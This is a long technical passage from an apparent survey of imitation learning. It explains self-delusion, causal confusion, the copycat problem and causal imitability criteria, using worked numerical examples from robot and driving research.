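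Swamy and colleagues then tested cloning on two simulated running robots. The demonstrator knew the first robot's target speed, but the imitator saw only whether the robot was above or below it. With the second robot, the imitator learned the target speed only at step 200. Each clone was trained on 25 demonstrations of 1,000 steps. Clones that also received the last few states and actions did worse on average than clones that saw only the current state. With DAgger, in which the demonstrator provides the correct actions for situations the imitator has reached, adding history caused no such drop and eventually helped the imitator predict the demonstrator's actions better.

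This result alone doesn't establish that self-delusion was the cause, because a clone trained on so few demonstrations may also learn the shortcut of copying the previous action. The experiments of Vuorio and colleagues separate these two explanations better because they used unlimited demonstrations. In one task, the pilot of a simulated spacecraft knew which of two controls fired the left engine and which fired the right, but the imitator didn't. In this task and two running tasks, a clone with memory scored far below an otherwise identical imitator trained with the hidden information. DAgger scored close to that imitator in all three.

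Their results are less encouraging for learners that interact only with the environment. They tried generative adversarial imitation learning, a widely used method of this type that trains the imitator until a second network can't tell its behavior from the demonstrator's. It did better than cloning in the spacecraft task but worse in both running tasks. So the guarantee for such learners applies only if training succeeds in matching the rewards, which is hard in practice.

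### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues also describe a training method that produces the interventional policy. For each training run, the trainer draws a value of the hidden variable and shows it only to the demonstrator. At every step, the imitator assigns a probability to each action, samples one and carries it out. The demonstrator then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The imitator's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action, and the run continues from the imitator's action. They call this counterfactual teaching because the training signal is an action the demonstrator did not carry out.

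The bandit shows why this works. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 1 first in 2,000 training runs. It chose without knowing the best arm, so arm 1 is the best in 400 of them. The pull fails in 100 of these 400 runs and in 1,200 of the other 1,600. In these 1,300 failed runs, the demonstrator says "arm 1" 60 times when it is the best arm and 120 times when it isn't. The label is therefore arm 1 in 180 of the 1,300 runs, or 14%, which is the probability that the interventional policy gives arm 1.

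In 2,000 demonstrations where the demonstrator pulled arm 1 first, arm 1 is the best arm in 1,200, because the demonstrator knew which arm was best. The pull fails in 300 of those 1,200 runs and in 600 of the other 800. After a failure, the demonstrator pulls arm 1 again in 180 of the 300 runs where it is the best arm and in 60 of the 600 where it isn't, which is 240 of 900, or 27%. A clone trained on these demonstrations learns this higher rate, although the history "arm 1, no reward" is the same in both datasets.

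Counterfactual teaching uses the same demonstrator labels as DAgger, but for a different reason. DAgger was designed to correct errors in unfamiliar situations, so its advantage over cloning shrinks as the clone becomes more accurate. Ortega and colleagues stress that when there is a hidden variable, the bias remains however accurate the clone is, which makes the demonstrator's labels necessary.

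Stored demonstrations can't replace these answers. Suppose a recorded run begins with arm 1, but the imitator samples arm 3. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after arm 3 was pulled, or what the demonstrator would have done next. The trainer could switch to a recording that begins with arm 3, but the hidden variable may be different in that one. Arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of the recordings that begin with it, whereas it should be the best 20% of the time after a random pull. Switching recordings would therefore bring back the bias that the method is supposed to remove. Ortega and colleagues left open how to build the necessary assumptions about the hidden variable into the training.

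### Committing to a guess

Recent work shows that removing self-delusion can create a different problem. Suppose a prize lies ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right of the start, and the imitator learns which only when it reaches one end. Until then, the demonstrator's answers point left in half the runs and right in the other half, wherever the imitator is standing. The interventional policy therefore chooses a direction at random at every step and takes 100 steps on average to reach either end. A clone of the demonstrations picks a direction once and keeps to it, so it reaches an end in ten steps. This latching is useful at least until the imitator reaches the wrong end.

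*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and reports that DAgger did worse than plain cloning in robot tasks with limited sensing. This seems to conflict with the good results for DAgger in Vuorio and colleagues' tasks, probably because the running robots in those tasks got some feedback at every step, while a robot that searches for an object by touch learns little until it has completed a whole attempt. Swamy and colleagues' bounds don't rule out such slow searching, because a delay that eventually ends doesn't affect them.

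Poddar and colleagues let the imitator make one or more attempts, then have an informed demonstrator perform a complete run with the same hidden state. The imitator learns to predict each action in that run from its own earlier attempts and the run so far. In effect, it treats its finished attempts as interventions but its steps within the current attempt as if they were the demonstrator's. After finding nothing at the left end, it walks straight to the right end.

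If the hidden state stays fixed across attempts, the demonstrator's runs can even be recorded in advance, provided the trainer can put the imitator into the same hidden state as in each recording. For example, a recording of someone fetching keys from a drawer would work if the trainer can put the keys back in that drawer and let the imitator search. This is easier to arrange than a demonstrator who answers questions at every step, but the recordings alone are not enough.

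Poddar and colleagues tested the method in eleven environments. In the hardest version of a simulated task, where a robot had to find and lift a cube using only touch and its own last action, the method succeeded about 92% of the time, against about 48% for cloning. On a real robot with its cameras switched off, they report a 40% gain over cloning, from ten trials of each policy. Planning programs and trained policies supplied the demonstrations, including roughly 24,000 runs for the touch task alone, far more than most projects could collect from people.

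Poddar and colleagues' method can't teach an imitator to look for information in ways that the demonstrator never needed. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is has no reason to shake the boxes first, so the imitator learns to open boxes one after another but never to shake them. Poddar and colleagues also warn that such exploration can be unsafe. An informed demonstrator would never open a box that held something dangerous, but an imitator that is still guessing might.

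An engineer can also reduce the difference in knowledge by telling the demonstrator less. If the demonstrator doesn't know c either, their actions depend only on the history. The term π(aᵢ | hᵢ, c) is then the same for every c, and the two posteriors are equal. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with people in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*. In two maze games, they showed demonstrators only their immediate surroundings, and in a robot task they masked the shape of the hole that a peg had to fit into. The demonstrators had to explore, and policies cloned from them did better on new mazes and shapes than policies cloned from fully informed people. The imitators saw the unmasked images, so the result concerns generalization to new tasks and doesn't test self-delusion directly. But the recordings did include examples of people searching for what they didn't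 know, which informed demonstrators rarely provide.

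## Why can a clone get worse when it is given more to see?

In the two-box game and the bandit, the clone fails because the demonstrator knew something the clone doesn't. But a clone can also fail when it sees everything the demonstrator saw, if the recording contains an extra input that predicts the demonstrator's actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on, so it fits the log well but drives badly. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

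Suppose the log has 1,000 frames and ten stops of 30 frames each, and the light is on in a frame only if the driver braked in the previous one. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. Those 20 errors leave the rule predicting 98% of the driver's actions. But when the network drives by this rule, the car never brakes, because the light starts off and only braking turns it on.

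Causal confusion means relying on a recorded variable that correlates with the demonstrator's action, such as this light, instead of on the action's cause. In the causal diagram, the previous moment influences both the light and the pedestrian's current position, but the driver reacts only to the pedestrian. The path light ← previous moment → pedestrian → action is open, so the light predicts the action. When the network drives, its own actions switch the light, so the light no longer provides the same information about pedestrians.

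The problem in this example doesn't require hidden state. By the same cancellation argument as for intentions, a clone with the full history and unlimited data would reproduce the driver's behavior exactly, with or without the light. But real clones have limited data. Only 20 frames in the log distinguish the rule about the light from the driver's real rule, and a network can fit the other 980 without using any information about the road.

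### Better predictions, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues recreated this situation in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (driving a car up a hill), Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained by trial and error. One clone received the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number in the corner of the screen. A second clone had the same network and demonstrations but received random noise in place of the previous action or, in the Atari games, the unaltered image.

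As the number of demonstrations grew, the second clone's score approached the demonstrator's. The first clone needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrator's held-out actions better than the second clone did, yet scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues see the same pattern in results by Wang and others, who trained driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions lowered the error in predicting held-out demonstrations from 0.99 to 0.83. But interventions rose from 1.3 to 2.9 and collisions from 3.4 to 6.5, although the collision counts varied widely.

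Engineers had run into this problem much earlier. According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), Muller and colleagues first noted in 2006 that past steering strongly predicts future steering, and Bansal and colleagues later reported the same for braking. In both cases, clones with access to history drove worse.

Codevilla and colleagues found a related failure in 2019 involving the car's speed. A stationary car in the record usually stays stationary, so a clone that stops at a traffic light may never start again. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues call this the inertia problem in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021). An early remedy was to give the network only a single frame, but a single frame doesn't show how fast other vehicles are moving (*End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera*, 2025).

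### Testing which inputs the demonstrator used

Each of n separate inputs either influences the demonstrator or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ candidate causal diagrams, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. De Haan and colleagues train one network to learn a policy for every diagram. For each training example, they pick a random subset of the inputs, set the rest to zero and tell the network which ones remain.

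They then choose among these policies by testing them in the environment. In one version, the imitator picks a subset of inputs, acts for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on these totals gives each input a weight, and in later episodes the imitator favors subsets with highly weighted inputs. This needs only 30 weights for 30 inputs, but it assumes that each input contributes separately to the reward. In the car example, subsets without the brake light would lead to fewer crashes, so the light's weight would fall.

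The other version uses the demonstrator's answers instead of rewards. The imitator collects situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, such as a pedestrian ahead while the light is off, and asks the demonstrator what to do.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version took tens of episodes to find the right inputs and come close to the score of the clone without the extra input. Generative adversarial imitation learning needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. The question version also improved the clones' scores in both tasks. DAgger needed hundreds of answers for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper to reach similar scores. But asking the demonstrator didn't help in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect guide to the score.

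The search also needs causes and correlates to be in separate inputs. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's inputs, the score after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165. For the games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat.

An engineer who knows the causal diagram can use it to choose the inputs without running trials. Finding the diagram from the record alone is harder. In MountainCar, the previous state and action fully determine the current state. Each input carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the demonstrator's action, but less than 0.03 bits once the previous state and action were known. An engineer using a standard test would therefore conclude that none of the inputs influenced the demonstrator, even though two of them did.

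Samsami and colleagues select the clone's inputs from the recorded demonstrations. They compress each view into 128 variables and keep those whose past values help predict the car's next speed. Only two variables pass this test. In a driving simulator, the method reduced the inertia problem by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. But the test finds the true causes only if the record contains everything that influences the speed, so it assumes there is no hidden state.

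### Copying the last action

Even without a dashboard light that shows the previous action, a network given the last two frames can often infer that action from the motion between them, and then predict that the demonstrator will repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. In their example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A clone that repeats the previous action matches the driver at every moment except the one when the driver sets off, so when the clone controls the car, it never sets off.

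Wen and colleagues expect this problem when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the history makes past actions easy to recover. They tested this on six simulated robots, using only joint positions as input, so it took two frames to show how fast the joints were moving. After cloning the demonstrators from two frames, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine.

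If a clone copies its own past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the demonstrator's, and in all six tasks they were. The error in predicting the clone's actions was about an eighth of the error for the demonstrator's in Hopper, and about a fortieth for the humanoid robot. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended, and some running robots never started to move.

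Yet the clone with two frames scored higher than the clone with one frame in five of the six tasks, though only barely on Hopper:

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, with Wen and colleagues' remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
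| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

So the copycat problem can either make a clone worse when it is given history or make it improve much less than the extra information would allow.

### Wrong causes or unfamiliar situations?

Spencer and colleagues attribute the problem to covariate shift, not to causal confounding. Covariate shift is the mismatch between the inputs a clone is trained on and the inputs it meets when it acts, and it also causes compounding error. For example, a clone that brakes by mistake sees a braking car in the next frame and brakes again. They point out that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is fully observed in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. Cloning would therefore recover the demonstrator's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation.

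Both descriptions fit the brake light. In the log of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes in 97% of the frames where the light is on. If someone switched the light on at random moments, the driver would brake in only 30% of those moments. The light alone is therefore confounded with braking. But given the whole image, including the pedestrian, the chance that the driver brakes is the same no matter who switched on the light. A clone that sees the whole image can therefore go wrong only because it has too little data, or too limited a model, to learn how the driver responds to whole images.

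Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, using T for the number of steps and ε for the clone's error per step. In the easy regime, the clone can represent the demonstrator's policy, so enough data reduces ε to zero.

In the hard regime, the clone can't reproduce the demonstrator's policy, and it also reaches situations that the demonstrator never visited. Its loss can then grow as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is its average error per step in the situations the demonstrator did visit. Avoiding this requires asking the demonstrator what to do in the new situations.

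The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these. The clone can't represent the policy, but it visits no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator did. Cloning then loses at most TCuε, where u is the largest loss from a single wrong action if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001, C = 20 and u = 1, the bound is 2, compared with 100 in the hard regime.

For the Goldilocks regime, they propose a family of methods called ALICE, which needs a simulator but no new answers from the demonstrator. One version runs the clone in the simulator and reweights the demonstrations to match the situations the clone visits. A recorded situation that the clone visits 20 times as often as the demonstrator did counts 20 times as much in training. If the weights are accurate, this removes the factor C and lowers the bound in the example from 2 to 0.1.

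Their experiments support the view that common benchmarks are in the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper against the demonstrator's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah against 4,487. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had reported that cloning did poorly, and got reasonable results by optimizing better and using different models. But because cloning did so well, these benchmarks left little room to show that ALICE improves on it.

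Spencer and colleagues concede that with an unobserved confounder, cloning would do badly even with unlimited data. Causal confusion of the brake-light kind disappears as data and coverage grow, but latching caused by a hidden context remains. Data is always limited in practice, so an engineer who sees a robot repeat itself can't tell from its behavior alone which problem it has.

### Remedies that use only the recordings

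Wen and colleagues remove information about the previous action from the clone. One part of their network condenses the frames into a summary eₜ, and another chooses an action from it. A separate network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the summary, while the first part learns to make that prediction difficult.

The previous and next actions are so similar that removing everything about the previous one from the summary eₜ would also remove much of what predicts the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action aₜ, so the summary loses only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. Formally, training maximizes the conditional entropy H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ). The full method also penalizes the total amount of information in the summary.

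This matters for the person who goes left twice or right twice, because the clone needs to remember its first turn. The second turn always equals the first, so an adversary that is given the second turn gains nothing from the summary. Training therefore doesn't penalize the clone for keeping the memory.

On Hopper, the adversary without the extra penalty raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though the clone's error in predicting the demonstrator's next action became about eleven times as large. Prediction error, the usual measure of success in supervised learning, was therefore a misleading guide to reward. With camera images, Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement from the method.

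Unlike the adversary, OREO, the method of *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), doesn't require the engineer to know which input causes the trouble. It first trains a network to sort image regions into kinds by appearance, such as the ball, the paddles or the score in Pong. While the clone trains, OREO hides each kind with probability 1/2, covering all regions of that kind together, so the clone can't depend on any single object.

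In 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, OREO raised the average score from 73% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%. The median rose only from 44% to 51%, and the score in Asterix fell from 292 to 181. Such losses may occur because OREO also hides the objects that the demonstrator used.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) keeps all the inputs but gives more weight to training examples where the demonstrator's action changes, because copying fails there. In the log of 1,000 frames, copying is wrong in 20. If each of those frames counted 49 times, the weighted error of copying would rise from 2% to 50%. This simple method outperformed the earlier remedies on simulated robots with camera images, and it made imitation from history effective in a driving simulator.

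These offline remedies lack the kind of guarantee that Swamy and colleagues' bounds give interactive learners, because hiding an object or reweighting a frame does not limit the imitation gap. Interaction also brought larger gains in the six-robot experiments. With 1,000 answers from the demonstrator, DAgger scored 2,170 on Walker2d, compared with 1,296 for the adversarial method.

Remedies that use only the record can be defended when there is no hidden state. The record then contains, in principle, what the clone needs, so a remedy only has to make limited data go further, and engineers can check in trial runs whether it does. The guarantees for interactive methods are conditional too, and letting an untrained car practice on the road is dangerous. This defense fails when a hidden fact affects both the demonstrator and the outcome, as in the town with the blocked road.

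### Long histories in 2025 and 2026

Newer robot policies can have the opposite of the copycat problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on two kinds of clones with 16 steps of history. Clones trained by regression, the older approach, produced actions that were easier to predict from the previous action than the demonstrator's. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions, produced actions that were much harder to predict than the demonstrator's.

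Past-token prediction, another remedy, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, which is almost the reverse of what the adversary does. In six simulated tasks, it improved the success of diffusion policies with history by more than 60% on average.

Results on real robots are less consistent. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang et al., 2026) tested four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Diffusion policies that saw only the current view succeeded 14.4% of the time on average, and policies with plain history succeeded 12.8% of the time. Past-token prediction raised the average to 31.8%, but it didn't help in the drawer search, where the robot pulls away from a drawer the same way whether its grasp failed or it found no key. In a task with marshmallows, a policy with plain history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper.

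Sobol Mark and colleagues blame a lack of coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. To test this, they trained a policy to track the number of buttons pressed so far, which was exactly what it needed to remember in a simulated password task. It tracked this number better on held-out demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs, the accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

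One proposed method uses a vision-language model to select a few past frames that show important events, so that the policy gets similar input from runs that differ in their details. It succeeded 53.6% of the time on the real robot. In one task, a policy given plain history did as well once there were enough demonstrations.

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of data more systematically by training almost 200 policies. They found plain history less fragile than earlier work had suggested. One network design failed in many of their tests, and they suspect that it explains some of the earlier failures. With a better design, 92 frames of history and 100 demonstrations, a real robot did well on a similar marshmallow task.

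When Agarwal and colleagues halved the usual amount of data, long histories still reduced success on some tasks. In one of these tasks, policies with longer histories predicted held-out demonstrations better but succeeded less often, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. In another, the robot had to push a block to the center and then back to its starting place. Policies that could push the block usually returned it to the right place, so the main difficulty was pushing rather than memory. This result fits Spencer and colleagues' account better than a simple habit of copying, but Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy only once. They add that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

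Much larger datasets seem to help. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) added memory to a large robot model trained on varied robot, image and video data. The model performed well with up to 54 seconds of past images and no special measures against copying. They think the size and variety of the data may explain this. *Workspace Models* (2026) still describes using plain history as infeasible for projects with little robot data.

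The car's current motion can act as the brake light did, because it reflects the driver's recent actions. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can get competitive scores from this motion and the navigation command alone, without seeing the road. According to *LaWanle* (2026), a common test that compares predicted paths with recorded ones rewards models for simply extending the car's current motion. Tests in which the model drives can rank the same systems differently.

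One response is to change the planner's inputs. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) adds a branch that plans from the surroundings without using the car's own motion, and reports much less reliance on the shortcut. Another is to change what the model learns from. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to noise in the recorded paths and adds training signals based on what the car perceives. Its system clearly outperformed earlier ones on Bench2Drive, a demanding test in which the model does the driving, but its average success rate was only 48.64%.

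## When can a single decision be imitated without seeing what the person saw?

The remedies for copying and causal confusion work when the record contains what the person responded to. Drone footage of highway traffic often lacks this information. Etesami and Geiger (2020) point out in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* that it leaves out the cars' indicator lights, which drivers use to coordinate.

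In their example, a driver in the fast lane comes up behind a car in the slower lane. Whenever the car ahead signals, the driver slows down and the car ahead moves into the fast lane. In the footage, no car pulls out in front of one that is speeding up. An engineer who thinks speeding up keeps the other car in its lane would conclude that a self-driving car can safely accelerate at any time. The engineer would be wrongly certain, as in the two-box game, and the self-driving car could crash.

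### A tail light that the drone can't see

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, reduce a similar situation to a few variables that are each 0 or 1. Z stands for the recorded speeds and positions, L for the front car's tail light, X for the driver's action and Y for the outcome, where 1 is good. The drone records Z and X but not L or Y. Z is a fair coin toss, and so is U, a separate influence on the tail light. The rest follows from three equations:

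L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal, and ¬ turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The four combinations of Z and L are equally likely:

| Z (recorded) | L (hidden) | Driver's action | Outcome of X = 0 | Outcome of X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

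The driver picks the good action in every row and so scores 1 on average. When Z = 0, an imitator that sees only Z could be in either of the first two rows. Each action is good in one of them and bad in the other, so either action scores 0.5 on average. The same holds when Z = 1, so every policy based on Z scores 0.5, including policies that choose at random.

The best possible clone takes each action half the time. Z and X then have the same joint distribution as in the driver's record, so more footage or a better fit can't raise its score.

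### Imitability and identifiability

A policy's outcome is identifiable if every model that fits both the causal diagram and the record gives that outcome the same probabilities, P(y | do(π)). An engineer can then calculate from the record how well the policy would do. The outcome is never identifiable when nobody recorded it, because swapping good and bad outcomes throughout the model would leave the record unchanged.

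The demonstrator's outcome distribution P(y) is imitable if the engineer can use the record to compute a policy π with P(y | do(π)) = P(y) in every model that fits the diagram. The engineer doesn't need to know P(y). If the demonstrator rarely crashes, the imitator will also rarely crash, even if nobody recorded the crashes.

Zhang and colleagues use two small diagrams to show that neither imitability nor identifiability implies the other. In the first, the action X affects a variable W, which affects an unrecorded outcome Y, and there are no other arrows. A clone that takes each action as often as the person did produces the same distribution of W and therefore of Y, so the outcome is imitable even though it is not identifiable.

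The second diagram has the same chain X → W → Y, but a hidden variable U also influences both X and Y, and this time the record includes Y. The effect of any policy is now identifiable by the front-door formula, which works out the effect of X on W and the effect of W on Y separately and then combines them:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) · P(x′)

But the person's outcome can't be imitated. Suppose U is a fair coin toss, X = U, W = X and Y = U ⊕ ¬W. The person always gets Y = 1. An imitator that doesn't know U gets Y = 1 half the time, whatever it does. (The formula works only if every combination of x and w occurs in the record, so W must contain a little noise, but this barely changes the result.) The engineer can calculate exactly how well each policy would do, but none does as well as the person.

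An engineer can also sometimes do better than the person. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver chooses the larger of two distances from the car in front 90% of the time and mistakenly chooses the smaller one the other 10%. A clone reproduces the mistakes, but an engineer who knows that a larger distance is better can derive a policy that always keeps the larger one. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore define an imitating policy as one that does at least as well as the demonstrator.

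### When the diagram permits cloning

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem proves that the demonstrator's outcome is imitable if the imitator observes every direct cause of the action shown in the diagram, and no other hidden variable influences both the action and something else in the diagram. Plain cloning is justified in this case because it learns the policy the imitator needs, P(x | direct causes). The person may still act partly at random, as long as whatever drives the randomness affects nothing else in the diagram.

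This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an imitator can sometimes succeed without seeing one of the action's direct causes. The general test is the π-backdoor criterion. The engineer erases all arrows that leave the action X, which leaves only the paths that connect X to the outcome Y through X's causes. The criterion holds if some set Z of the imitator's inputs blocks all of these paths. The inputs can't include anything that the action affects. Zhang and colleagues prove that the outcome is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and that the policy P(x | z) then imitates it.

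To see why the criterion is sufficient, write the person's outcome as

P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z)

where the sum runs over all values of x and z. The last term contains do(x) because, once z is known, the person's choice carries no further information about the hidden causes of the outcome. Seeing the action and setting it therefore lead to the same prediction. The imitator changes only the middle term, and it uses the same probabilities there, so the sum stays the same.

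Conversely, if no set of inputs blocks all the paths, a path through hidden variables stays open, and Zhang and colleagues use it to build a model in which every policy fails. In this model, each hidden variable on the path is a fair coin toss, and each of the other variables is the exclusive or of its causes. Each coin reaches the outcome by exactly two routes and cancels itself out, so the person always gets the same outcome. When an imitator sets the action, it cuts one of one coin's two routes. That coin no longer cancels, and it is independent of everything the imitator sees, so the outcome becomes a coin toss.

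The tail-light equations are a model of this kind, because U affects the outcome both through the driver's action and directly through the light. In the diagram, Z doesn't block the path X ← L → Y, so the outcome is not imitable.

If the arrow from the light to the outcome is removed, the remaining paths between action and outcome all pass through Z, so the outcome is imitable with P(x | z). For example, if Y = X ⊕ Z, the driver still reacts to the light, but the light no longer directly affects the outcome, so the driver and the clone both score only 0.5.

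Whether such an arrow exists depends on the outcome the engineer cares about. At the fork with two open roads, the driver's destination has an arrow to whether the car arrives where the passenger wanted to go, but not to whether it arrives without a collision.

"Not imitable" means that in at least one model that fits the diagram, no policy can match the demonstrator's results. Imitation may still be possible in the real situation. If the light matters only slightly to the outcome, the clone's loss will be small, but the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is.

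### Choosing the inputs

The criterion also rules out harmful inputs, like the compass in the robot mazes. Zhang and colleagues add a car on the left to the tail-light example. Its braking, W, depends on both the tail light, L, and the weather. The weather also affects the outcome, Y, but in this version the tail light affects Y only through the driver's action, X. W is then a collider, and an imitator that uses it opens the path X ← L → W ← weather → Y.

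Their simplest version of this problem has no Z. The light and the weather are each 1 with probability 0.62, the driver's action equals the light, and the outcome is good if the action differs from the weather. The left car brakes only if the light and the weather are both 1. The driver succeeds 47% of the time, and so does a clone that receives no input. A clone that sees the left car succeeds only 29% of the time.

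When the left car isn't braking, the light and the weather can't both be 1, so they usually differ, and the driver succeeds in 76% of these cases. The clone picks each action as often as drivers did when the left car wasn't braking, but without regard to the actual light, so it succeeds in 47% of them. When the left car is braking, both the driver and the clone always fail.

Zhang and colleagues searched for probabilities that make this difference large, so their result shows how bad an extra input can be, not how bad it usually is. They then repeated the test with real car speeds from drone recordings and made-up values for the other variables. The absolute differences between the imitator's and the driver's outcome probabilities summed to 0.002 when the imitator used only the front car's speed and to 0.29 when it also used the left car.

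Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that if any set of inputs passes the test, so does the set of all available inputs that directly or indirectly cause the action or the outcome. An engineer therefore needs to test only that set. The left car's braking causes neither the action nor the outcome, so it is not in the set. With several decisions in a row, a later action can make up for an earlier one, which changes the test.

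### When the numbers permit what the diagram doesn't

The π-backdoor criterion uses only the diagram, but an engineer with recorded data also knows the probabilities of the recorded variables. Zhang and colleagues call an outcome practically imitable if some policy matches it in every model that fits both the diagram and these probabilities.

Take the chain X → W → Y again, with a hidden variable that influences X and Y. Let X = A ⊕ U, W = X ⊕ N and Y = W ⊕ U, where U is the hidden variable and A and N are independent noise. U is 1 with probability 0.9 and N with probability 0.1. By the front-door formula, always choosing X = 0 gives a good outcome 82% of the time and always choosing X = 1 gives one 18% of the time. Any success rate between the two is possible with a mixture. Whether the person's own rate lies in this range depends on A, which only adds randomness to the person's choice:

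| Probability that A = 1 | Person's success | Plain clone's success | Policy that matches the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 66% | 60% | X = 0 three times in four |
| 0.90 | 82% | 70% | always X = 0 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 75% | none |

The middle row is Zhang and colleagues' own example. All three rows have the same diagram, and the π-backdoor criterion rejects it.

This calculation requires a record of the outcome. If there is none, the engineer can look for a surrogate, which is a recorded variable S through which all of the action's influence on the outcome passes. Sales might be a surrogate for profit, for example. The engineer works out how each policy would change S and solves P(s | do(π)) = P(s). A policy that reproduces the distribution of sales also reproduces the distribution of profit, even if the engineer has no idea how sales turn into profit. If S has two values and the policy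 uses no inputs, the required probability of X = 1 is

α = [P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))]

If α isn't between 0 and 1, no such policy exists.

Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 random models with a surrogate and this kind of confounding. About half allowed a matching policy. In those, plain cloning missed the person's outcome distribution by 0.015 on average, compared with 0.002 for their method. This kind of confounding therefore caused little error in a typical random model, although it can cause large errors in some models.

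They also tested whether neural networks could do the calculation when W is an image. They replaced the two values of W with pictures of handwritten zeros and ones, trained a network to reproduce the whole record, and then looked for a good policy inside this model. The remaining error was 0.06, against 0.19 for cloning. They ran this 16 times and discarded three runs in which the image network's training had collapsed.

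### Links that exist only sometimes

A causal diagram can allow for an influence that is absent most of the time. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of a driver who keeps to a speed limit that is missing from the record. The limit affects both the driver's speed and the outcome, so the outcome isn't imitable. In heavy traffic, however, the other cars determine the driver's speed and the limit has no effect on it. Jamshidi and colleagues label the arrow from the limit to the speed with this condition.

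The label makes the driver's outcome imitable in heavy traffic but not overall, because both arrows remain in light traffic. In general, an outcome with such labels is imitable only if it passes the ordinary test in every context. Passing in every context is also enough if nothing except other context variables influences the contexts. For example, if in light traffic the limit affected the driver's speed but not the outcome, each context would pass the test, even though the combined diagram would still show both arrows and fail. The imitator could then use one policy in heavy traffic and another in light traffic.

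The number of contexts can grow exponentially with the number of context variables. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the general decision problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Still, in random diagrams with up to hundreds of variables, having just three context variables made a clearly larger share of outcomes imitable.

Labels can also make a surrogate usable. Suppose a company sets its prices by looking at demand, which also affects sales but isn't recorded. During a recession it ignores demand, because there are too few customers at any price. The engineer can therefore estimate how prices affect sales from the recession data and use this effect for the boom years too. In a simulation of this example, the company's expected reward was 1.367. Two forms of cloning reached 1.19, and the method with labels reached 1.358.

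### An imitator that sees more than the recording

A camera on the self-driving car might see the tail light even if the drone's camera misses it. Etesami and Geiger show that the engineer can then sometimes recover the driver's policy from the drone's poor recording, if the engineer knows the drone camera's error rates.

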